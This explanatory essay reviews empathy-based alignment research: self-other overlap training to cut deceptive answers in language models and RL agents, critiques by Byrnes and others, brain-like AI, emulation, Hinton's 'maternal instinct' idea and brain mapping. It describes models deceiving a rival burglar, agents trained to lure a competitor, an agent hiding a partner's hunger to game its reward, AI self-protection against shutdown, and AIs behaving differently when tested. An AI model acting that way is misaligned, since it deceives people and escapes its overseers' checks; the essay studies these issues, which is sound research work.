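AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, tried to use empathy to make language models more honest. *Self-Other Overlap*, a post from July 2024, introduced the method, which trains a model to have similar internal activity when it reasons about itself and about others. Neuroscience findings inspired the method. People who have done something extraordinarily altruistic show more overlap than usual between their brain responses to their own distress and to another person's, while people with psychopathic traits show less overlap in response to pain. These findings are correlations, so they don't show that more overlap would make anyone kinder.

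Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, applied the method to three language models. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in who is involved. In one prompt, the model wants to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob wants to steal the object and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. They ran the model on both and recorded the activity at one chosen layer. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the n numbers recorded for the two prompts, the training loss is

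L = (1/n) × Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

Training then adjusts the model to reduce L. The loss contains nothing about honesty, and training does not use the model's answers. Training all three models five times each took only about 65 minutes on a single graphics card.

The researchers gave each trained model a scenario about a house with a cheap object in one room and an expensive one in another. The model's role is to steal the expensive object, which a burglar called Bob also wants to steal. Bob asks where it is, and the researchers counted an answer as deceptive if it sent him to the cheap object. They tested each model on 250 versions with objects and rooms that hadn't appeared in training. They also wrote new scenarios, including a treasure hunt and an escape room in which the model competes with Bob for the key.

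| | Mistral (7 billion parameters) | Gemma 2 (27 billion) | CalmeRys (78 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers before training | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| With a request to be honest | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| After training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Treasure hunt, after training | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Escape room, after training | 59.2% | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| General ability (MT-Bench, out of 10), before and after | 7.26, 7.30 | 8.81, 8.40 | 8.96, 8.50 |

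Before training, all three models were deceptive in nearly every treasure hunt and escape room. The two larger models therefore applied what they had learned to stories they hadn't seen, while the smallest mostly didn't. The larger models also lost 0.4 or 0.5 points of general ability, and the smallest lost none. The results seem to depend on details of the set-up. The workshop abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports that deception fell from 95.2 to 15.9 percent for the same Mistral model. Carauleanu and colleagues have published their test scenarios and training settings, so others can investigate how the set-up affects the results.

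### Honesty, or a mix-up about who wants what

The large drop in deceptive answers may have little to do with honesty. A model choosing a room for itself will name the one with the object it is seeking. If training makes it process the question about Bob in the same way, it will give the same answer for Bob. That answer is true, but the model may have given it only because it failed to distinguish Bob from itself.

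One critic thinks this problem makes the whole proposal unworkable. An assistant has to distinguish its own situation from its user's to be useful. If someone asks an AI for a sandwich, it should get one for that person, not for itself. Another critic made the same objection using coffee as the example.

AE Studio's researchers answer that they want to remove only some of the differences between how a model represents itself and how it represents others. A model should still distinguish between itself and its user when the question is who has a biological body, but not when it is whether to be truthful about its values. The researchers also tested whether the trained models could still tell themselves and Bob apart. The model and Bob have each seen the same kind of object in a different room, and the model has to say where Bob thinks the object is. Two models answered perfectly, and the largest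 got 95 percent right. This rules out a complete confusion of self and other, but keeping track of what Bob has seen is easier than keeping track of what he wants.

Another explanation is harder to rule out with these tests. The model may have learned to name the room with the valuable object whatever the question. Such a model would get a perfect score, because that room is the honest answer in every scenario that measures deception. Some of the published answers seem to fit this explanation. After training, Mistral sends Bob to the espresso machine but adds that the plastic fork in the other room is a decoy to mislead others, which is an odd thing for an honest adviser to say. A better test would include a burglar who is looking for the fork, so that the honest answer is the room with the cheap object.

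Another problem is that this test rewards the model for helping a burglar. The model gives up the goal the prompt assigned, but it loses nothing by abandoning a goal that exists for only one sentence. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the model would be honest when honesty required a real sacrifice.

The internal measurements are mixed too. Across one type of layer, the difference between self and other fell by about a quarter in Mistral and almost half in CalmeRys. It didn't change in Gemma, although Gemma's deceptive answers fell by 90 percentage points. Carauleanu and colleagues then found a drop in a different type of layer in Gemma. They had acknowledged in *Self-Other Overlap* that they didn't know whether words like "yourself" activate a model's representation of itself. In a story about burglars, the model may represent "you" as just another character.

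#### An agent that ignores its rival

They also tested the method on small RL agents, where the effect of the training is easier to see. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, while a red agent doesn't and so follows the blue one. The researchers first rewarded the blue agent when the red agent ended up near the fake landmark, and the blue agent learned to lead the red one there before heading for the goal.

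They then added the overlap loss while keeping the reward for deception. The loss compared the blue agent's activity when the red agent was out of sight ("self") with its activity when the red agent was nearby ("other"). A second term in the loss kept the blue agent's movements close to what they had been, to preserve its skill. After 10,000 more episodes, the blue agent behaved much like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive.

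This loss trains the agent to react the same way whether or not the red agent is there. An agent that ignores its rival can neither lure it into a trap nor help it, and in people we would call this indifference rather than empathy.

The same thing probably also explains why they could tell the deceptive agent from an honest one every time by averaging the overlap over 500 or more episodes. Only the deceptive agent had been rewarded for attending to its rival, so it isn't surprising that the rival's presence changed its internal activity more. The researchers hope that overlap will be hard to fake, but neither agent had any reason to try faking it.

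### Whether the overlap would last

Byrnes argues that further training will remove self-other overlap, the same objection he has raised to Millidge's theory. An agent that expects reward when Joe eats a cookie, only because this resembles eating one itself, will stop expecting it after Joe eats enough cookies and the agent gets no reward.

A defender of the method replied that people don't unlearn their empathy completely, and suggested that a taste for risk might protect it when little is at stake. Byrnes found this unconvincing, because people know for certain who is eating the cookie. He thinks the brain must have a special mechanism that prevents the unlearning and that researchers should find out what it is, and the defender agreed.

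The experiment with the blue agent offers some evidence, since the overlap loss held up against a reward that favoured deception, at least while both applied. A more informative test would remove the overlap loss, keep the reward, and measure how quickly the traps came back. Developers could instead leave the loss on permanently, but then it would compete with everything else they wanted the model to learn about how it differs from its users.

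Byrnes also doubts that reliable overlap would be enough. An AI that suffers whenever people suffer might decide to kill everyone painlessly, which is a familiar problem with sympathy as the only motive.

The method has one attraction in light of his other arguments. A reward that depends only on outward behaviour teaches an AI not to get caught, and the overlap loss doesn't depend on outward behaviour. Critics reply that this doesn't make the effects of the training more durable, because an AI that can reflect on its own motives will know it isn't Bob and may keep or discard the habits it got from overlap training. The same is true of habits from any other training method, so this is more a reason for modest expectations than for preferring another method.

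To show that overlap itself matters, the researchers would need a better comparison than a request to be honest, which had no effect on any of the models. The obvious alternative is training on outward behaviour. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) used RL over whole conversations and reduced deception by 77.6 percent on a housing task, close to Mistral's drop of about 77 percent in the burglar test. The tasks are too different to rank the methods, but the similar figures make it hard to argue that empathy was essential.

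*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) includes the kind of comparison that the overlap work lacks. It tests a related method, which trains a model's internal moral categories instead of its representations of self and other, against the original models, a standard method that trains on preferred answers, and a shuffled control. The shuffled control helps to show whether the content of the training matters. On nine benchmarks not used in training, the internal method had mixed effects on the models' explicit moral judgments but made their behaviour hold up more consistently under attack and in unfamiliar formats. This is some support for training a model's internal representations, though not for empathy in particular.

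### What the experiments leave out

None of these RL agents is brain-like in the sense that matters for Byrnes's forecast. They have no learned world model to plan with, and they stop learning when the experiment ends. The Possessor in the food-sharing task has a network with layers of only 16 units. Such an agent can't search for loopholes in its reward function, so its good behaviour is little evidence that there are none.

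The experiments also test something like Sympathy Reward by itself. The agents get no reward for being well thought of and have no self-image to live up to, although Byrnes considers this kind of motivation essential for keeping sympathy in check. They don't have to decide who is a friend. In these RL experiments, they also don't have to care about a person, whose needs are very different from their own.

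These experiments haven't really tested whether agents help when unobserved. A Possessor with the added drive would feed the Partner whether or not anyone was watching, but only because a programmer made the Partner's hunger part of the Possessor's reward. It is harder to say what the Possessor would do if it could avoid seeing the hunger.

Researchers could test this now by giving the Possessor a curtain that hides the Partner. Suppose the reward counts the Partner's hunger only while the Partner's expression is visible. When the Partner is hungry, drawing the curtain reduces the Possessor's drive by 0.5 × 3.00 = 1.50. Drawing it takes a turn, so the Possessor runs the same 10 percent risk of going hungry as when it passes the food. That risk lowers the expected reward by 0.29, to 1.21, which is slightly more than the 1.18 for passing the food. The Possessor would therefore do better by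 drawing the curtain, and it could then eat all the food itself.

In Byrnes's account, a child keeps worrying about a friend she can no longer see because her reward depends on what she believes. A Possessor built that way would gain nothing from a curtain. It would need to remember that the Partner was hungry and predict that it still was, which requires a world model that these agents lack. It could also increase its reward in a new way, by coming to believe that the Partner had found food elsewhere.

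## Whether AI should be made brain-like in order to be safe

If an AI as a whole were enough like a person, nobody would have to add empathy to it piece by piece. Some researchers therefore want to make AI resemble the brain.

The best argument for making AI brain-like is that it might then share people's concepts and apply them to new cases as people would. Suppose a hospital manager tells a new nurse to keep the patients comfortable. The nurse knows this doesn't mean sedating everyone, because she and the manager have much the same idea of comfort. When a new treatment arrives, they will probably extend that idea to it in similar ways. An AI with very different concepts could agree with people about every familiar case and still judge the first unfamiliar one differently.

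A human-like mind might also be easier to understand, and we would already know its typical faults. Societies have dealt with greed, favouritism and wounded pride for thousands of years, and have developed audits, courts and elections to limit the damage. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) hope that neuroscience could lead to "familiar human-like intelligence, which we have experience dealing with".

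How much making an AI brain-like improves safety depends on what it shares with us. A nurse who shares her manager's concept of comfort also wants her patients to be comfortable, but an AI could have the concept without the desire. Audits and courts work on people partly because people can't copy themselves or think a hundred times faster than the auditor, as an AI might.

### Borrowing the brain's strengths

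Mineault and his co-authors know that people are an odd model for safety, since we wage war and favour our own group. They don't think copying an admirable individual such as Gandhi would solve this, because even identical twins can live very different lives. They propose copying only selected properties of the brain.

Their roadmap describes eight routes. The most concrete starts from a weakness of artificial vision. An attacker can change a photograph of a chihuahua too slightly for anyone to notice, yet make an image recogniser confidently label it a microwave. Animal vision is much harder to fool. To find out why, researchers could show a mouse thousands of pictures while recording from its visual cortex, and train an artificial network to predict how each neuron responds. They could examine the workings of this "digital twin" far more easily than those of the mouse's brain. If they found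 what makes the mouse's vision robust, they could build that into an AI.

Two other routes simulate whole brains, one from recordings of activity and behaviour and the other from the biology of individual cells. Developers could also fine-tune AI on brain recordings, train it on a curriculum that repeats some of evolution's lessons, or build better models of human reasoning. One of the last two routes is to interpret AI systems with neuroscientists' methods. The other, which includes Byrnes's work, is to try to infer the brain's own reward functions.

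Most of these routes would improve something other than an AI's motives. A ruthless agent with robust vision would still be ruthless, and it would recognise objects more reliably. Mineault and colleagues prefer methods that help safety without greatly increasing capability, but a method that makes AI work reliably in unfamiliar places will usually improve both safety and capability. Of these routes, work on reward functions is the most relevant to whether an AI would care about anyone.

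### Copying a particular person

Whole brain emulation would copy a person's motives along with the rest of their mind. *Biological superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that minds closely modelled on human brains would avoid the alignment problem if they arrived before AGI. Byrnes claims, more modestly, that we would roughly know what we were getting with an emulation. Emulated people could work on alignment and do the jobs that companies want AGI for, which would make a ban on AGI easier to maintain.

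It would be hard to emulate a human brain before someone builds brain-like AGI. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* for decades and still have no convincing emulation of the worm. A wiring diagram leaves out a lot, including which genes are active in each cell and the chemical signals that travel outside the synapses. Nobody can simulate all of this in full detail, so researchers have to work out which details matter. Byrnes thinks that by the time they understand the brain well enough to do that, they will also understand it well enough to build brain-like AGI, which is easier than emulation, and that somebody will build it.

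*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a true emulation would be worth the considerable risk of giving one person so much power. But it also argues that any project that made real progress would first produce partial emulations, such as an accurate model of how neurons learn, and that AI developers would use these to build something that wasn't a person. On this view, solving anywhere from 5 to 95 percent of whole brain emulation makes the world more dangerous.

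With invented numbers, suppose a project has a 4 percent chance of complete success, which would reduce the risk of extinction by 30 percentage points. It also has a 40 percent chance of getting stuck partway, which would increase the risk by 4 points. The expected change in risk is

−0.04 × 30 + 0.40 × 4 = +0.4 points

so the project does harm on average. If the chance of success were 6 percent, the result would be −0.2, and the project would be worth doing. Nobody can estimate the chance of success that precisely, so the argument can't settle the matter by itself. It does show that a small chance of a wonderful result may not justify a large chance of a partial one.

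The essay also discusses shortcuts a project might take. One is to use machine learning to fill in whatever the project failed to measure, but training a missing part until it works doesn't make it work as the human part does. The result might behave like a person for thirty seconds and then become increasingly strange. Another shortcut is to copy only the fast electrical signals, without learning how neurons change. The author expects this to produce a person who can't form new memories or concepts and would be about as useful as a present-day LLM. Secrecy might keep partial results away from AI developers, but the author doubts that a project large enough to succeed could keep its methods secret for years.

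The author is not a neuroscientist, and accepts that the conclusion would change if emulation turned out to be easy.

### Vulnerable robots and artificial mothers

Other proposals would copy one part of human nature instead of a whole person. In "Preventing antisocial robots" (2023), Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues warn that an AI that recognises emotions and performs concern without feeling anything would resemble a sociopath. They argue that it needs to be vulnerable itself, so that harm means something to it. Yoshida and Man's food-sharing agents, which can represent a partner's hunger through their own, are a simple version of this idea. But an AI with something to lose has a reason to protect itself, including from people who want to switch it off.

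Geoffrey Hinton wants AI to have maternal instincts, a proposal widely covered after he spoke at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that he offered it to counter AI's tendency to seek more control. He expects any clever agent to want control and its own survival, so he doubts that people could keep a superintelligence submissive. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. According to ABC17 News, he said it wasn't clear to him how to give AI such instincts technically, but that researchers had to work on it.

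Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and longtime friend of Hinton's, called this "the wrong way to frame it", KVIA reported. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection points to a weakness in the analogy. A baby can make its mother get up at night, but it can't decide where the family lives or refuse a vaccination. Most people would want more say over their lives, and unlike a baby, they wouldn't grow up to be the AI's equal. A devoted mother may also put her own child far ahead of everyone else's, so it would matter whom the AI regarded as its children.

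Yann LeCun took Hinton's proposal as a simplified version of his own. In a LinkedIn post quoted by TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts*, he wrote that developers should hardwire AI so that it can act only to complete the objectives people give it, within built-in limits. His two most important limits are submission to humans and empathy. He would add many simple ones, such as a rule against running people over, which The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* also mentions. But Hinton thinks submission won't work, so the two agree less than LeCun's comparison suggests. Hardwiring empathy also requires someone to define it in a form a machine can compute, which is much harder than writing a rule against running people over.

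Some critics doubt that maternal instinct exists. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, points out that many women don't bond with their babies immediately and that the bond often develops over time. This is a fair objection to the idea that mothers love their babies automatically. But a bond can depend on both inborn drives and experience, as Byrnes thinks friendship does, and CNN reports that Hinton mentioned social pressure on mothers as well as instinct. If experience does matter, the engineering is harder, because developers would have to give the AI the right experiences as well as the right drive.

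Hinton returned to the idea at a 2026 conference in Toronto. He said that AIs should care more about us than about themselves, and that only such AIs could protect us from rogue ones. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* quotes him calling this "the best I can do here, so far".

In October, at the Starmus festival in Tenerife, he discussed an AI that could rewrite its own code. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports his answer. A mother whose baby is crying might long for sleep, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that gets her out of bed, because she knows the baby would suffer without it.

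Hinton's argument is sound for an agent that already cares what happens to the baby. Such an agent is like the campaigner in Byrnes's example, who refuses a drug that would make him stop caring about nuclear weapons. But an AI that only found crying unpleasant would have good reason to remove that reaction from itself, or to silence the baby. The argument therefore explains how an AI might keep a good motive, but not how to give it one.

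At the same festival, he warned of a "Volkswagen effect", named after the cars that behaved differently during emissions tests. If an AI can tell when people are testing it, its developers will have trouble finding out whether it has the instinct. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) adds that no one has demonstrated a reliable way to make a superintelligence put people first.

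### Getting the ability without the kindness

The main argument against making AI brain-like is that developers would probably reproduce the cortex, the dangerous half, before the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex is fairly uniform, so someone who understood one patch would understand a lot of the rest. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, though, understanding the circuit for thirst doesn't explain the one for friendship. Byrnes considers the cortex easier to reverse-engineer.

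Researchers also have more reason to start there, since general intelligence doesn't seem to need most human drives. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone says Byrnes is probably right about this, and that an AI already trained on human text might need even fewer drives than a person does. A company could therefore have a useful, profitable product long before anyone had worked out how the brain produces compassion.

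If the missing learning algorithm works equally well with any reward function, a project that sets out to build a safe, human-like AI could easily end up supplying it to people who care less about safety. The founders' good intentions wouldn't protect anyone if those people gave it a dangerous reward function.

Seth Herd co-wrote the 2017 paper by Jilk and colleagues that proposed giving AGI human social drives and a family, but he no longer thinks that being fairly human-like would be enough to make an AGI safe. One reason is that an AGI probably won't have human social instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer. The other is that people behave well largely because of the society around them, which an AGI wouldn't share.

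Herd also thinks people are less well aligned than the hopeful argument assumes, even in their usual surroundings. Ordinary people with normal social instincts took part in slavery and genocide, so he doesn't believe that psychopaths or mistaken beliefs alone explain these atrocities. Some persuaded themselves that the victims had started it or weren't fully human, which let them go on thinking well of themselves. Others knew better but feared what would happen to their families if they refused.

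One reply is that an LLM has no peers to put pressure on it. That may be true of a chatbot answering one person, but it is less reassuring when many AI agents work together. Even without peers, a powerful AI that took pride in its own goodness could deceive itself into believing that the people it was harming deserved it.

An AGI with all the relevant human drives, in the right proportions, might well still be safer than one with none. But no developer can build such an AGI today, and copying whatever is easiest to copy won't produce one.

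### Studying the steering subsystem first

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes argues that neuroscientists should change the order of their work so that they understand the hypothalamus and brainstem first, especially the circuits behind social instincts, and the cortex as long afterwards as possible. If they understood the cortex first, people would be experimenting with algorithms capable of AGI, and even those who wanted to make them compassionate wouldn't know how.

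He says nearly all the best neuroscientists with a talent for AI now study the cortex and the other learning regions instead of the source of the reward.

Slower progress in understanding the cortex would also give safety researchers more time. Byrnes considers other effects of delay, such as cheaper chips, changes in international competition or another kind of AGI arriving first, but he doesn't think any of them outweighs this benefit.

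He supports connectomics, the mapping of how neurons connect to each other, because he expects it to help much more with the steering subsystem than with the cortex. A map of an adult cortex would mostly record what that animal had learned, like having an LLM's trained weights without the code that trained it. Scientists have also already published a lot about the cortex's structure, so another map might not add much.

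Byrnes wants to understand the inborn wiring of the hypothalamus, but researchers have traced only the parts that interest them. For example, they know a lot about hunger because of interest in obesity, and far less about friendship. A complete map would also show the neglected circuits, though researchers would still need experiments to find out what each one does.

The species matters as well. Byrnes suspects that human social drives may differ in important ways even from a chimpanzee's, so a mouse brain might not be enough.

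#### The price of a map

Marblestone runs Convergent Research, which sets up organisations to solve particular scientific problems. One of them, E11 Bio, is trying to make brain mapping cheaper. With older methods, researchers cut the brain into extremely thin slices, image them with an electron microscope, and then have to correct the computer's tracing of each neuron by hand. E11 uses light microscopes and gives neurons molecular labels, which should make it easier to follow a neuron from slice to slice and should also show what kind of cell it is.

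Marblestone told Patel that mapping a first mouse brain would once have cost several billion dollars, and that the aim is to bring this down to the low tens of millions. A human brain is about a thousand times bigger, so if mapping a mouse brain cost $20 million and the cost rose in proportion to size, mapping a human brain would cost $20 billion. But Marblestone doesn't think anyone needs to map a whole human brain. He wants maps of a whole mouse brain, a human steering subsystem, and the brains of several mammals with different social instincts. Byrnes estimates that the steering subsystem is less than a tenth of the brain's volume, so mapping a human one would cost under $2 billion at the same rate.

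Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, propose a smaller start. They ask the US Congress for $150 million over five years to map five brains and publish the results. Two would be from mice, one male and one female. The others would be from a prairie vole (which forms lasting pairs), a tree shrew (which is territorial), and a naked mole-rat (which lives in highly cooperative colonies). Comparing them could show which reward circuits mammals share and which are linked to a particular way of life. In the fourth year, alignment researchers would search the maps for circuits worth copying.

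The four species also differ in many ways unrelated to kindness. If the vole has a circuit that the shrew lacks, that circuit might be involved in pair bonding, diet or burrowing. The comparison would suggest which cells to study, and researchers would then have to switch those cells on and off to learn what they do, as they did in the mice that groom a stressed partner.

Andrew Payne leads E11 Bio, so both authors have an interest in the technology. The safety case needs support from people without such an interest, but the authors' interest isn't a reason to dismiss the plan.

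### Whether the two kinds of knowledge come apart

The case for connectomics depends on whether researchers can learn about the steering subsystem without learning much more about the cortex. Marblestone's interview gives some reasons to doubt that they can, although he supports connectomics.

Patel asked Marblestone how a map of neurons could reveal the learning algorithm. Marblestone answered that it would supply a huge number of constraints on existing theories. For example, it could show whether the prefrontal cortex connects to hearing regions in the same way as to vision regions, which nobody knows. Data like this could help researchers choose between theories of how the cortex learns. Marblestone presents this as a benefit, but anyone who shares Byrnes's worries should see it as a drawback, and as a reason to think that "only slightly helpful" for the cortex may be too optimistic.

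Marblestone's other answer raises a bigger problem. He suspects that the brain learns so much from so little data because evolution gave it many specific training signals, which switch on for different regions at different stages of development. AI researchers have mostly used simple signals, such as predicting the next word. If he is right, the steering subsystem partly explains human intelligence, and decoding it would help developers build more capable AI even if they ignored everything about compassion.

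Byrnes can reply that the signals behind efficient learning, such as curiosity, are different from the signals behind friendship. This is plausible, and Marblestone himself expects capability to need only a few drives. But researchers wouldn't know which circuits produced which signals until they had studied them, and a map of the hypothalamus would contain both kinds.

Social drives also depend on the learning subsystem. In Byrnes's theory, the brain uses learned predictors to recognise that a friend is sad, and it pauses the predictors' learning at certain moments. Copying this into an AI would require knowing how the predictors learn as well as which inborn signals train them. That is probably much less than knowing the whole algorithm of the cortex, but it means that understanding social drives can't be completely separated from understanding the learning subsystem.

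So the two kinds of knowledge overlap more in some research than in others. A study of which hypothalamic cells respond to a friend's distress seems unlikely to help anyone build a better learner. A complete map of a mouse's brain is harder to judge, and a tool that makes all such maps cheap is the hardest, because its inventors can't control which brain regions other people study.

### What to publish

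Secrecy would defeat much of the purpose of studying social drives. If many groups build brain-like AGI at around the same time, a good reward function will help only if they can all find it. But there is a case for keeping discoveries about the cortex secret, since each additional group that knows its algorithm makes it harder for anyone to slow down.

This suggests that a mapping project could start with the hypothalamus and brainstem, release those data immediately, and delay releasing its most detailed data on the cortex. Marblestone and Payne instead plan to make all their maps open. They promote the project partly by saying it would help American leadership in AI and the development of energy-efficient, brain-inspired chips, and they would finish with a workshop on treatments and "brain-inspired neuromorphic spin-offs". Those benefits may help persuade Congress, but some of them come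 from speeding up the development that worries Byrnes.

The essay arguing against emulation expresses only slight confidence that connectomics is an exception. It cites a neuroscientist at Flourish, the company studying cortical columns, who wants to collect brain data at several scales to find the brain's "core algorithm". Such a company would welcome cheaper tools, whatever their inventors intended.

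Delaying the release of cortical data would give safety researchers some extra time at most, because such a company could still make its own maps. It would also slow medical research on conditions such as autism and schizophrenia, which Marblestone and Payne think may involve differences in long-range wiring. The benefits of mapping only the steering subsystem seem to outweigh the risks if Byrnes's theory is roughly right. Whether the same is true of open whole-brain maps depends on how much the cortical data would add to what companies can already find out, and the experts who support connectomics disagree about that.

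Brain maps may arrive too late to do much good or much harm. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that it was "not crazy" to hope for a complete map of a primate brain in the 2020s and of a human brain in the 2030s. A software engineer in a Princeton laboratory that had helped to map the fruit fly's brain replied that even a mouse brain would take about a decade, with some optimism, and a primate brain probably a few decades. Byrnes said he had meant only that the earlier dates weren't impossible. Marblestone thinks transformative AI may be about ten years away, which would leave time for a well-funded project to produce something useful. If LLMs become transformative in the next few years instead, he doesn't expect a connectome to make much difference.
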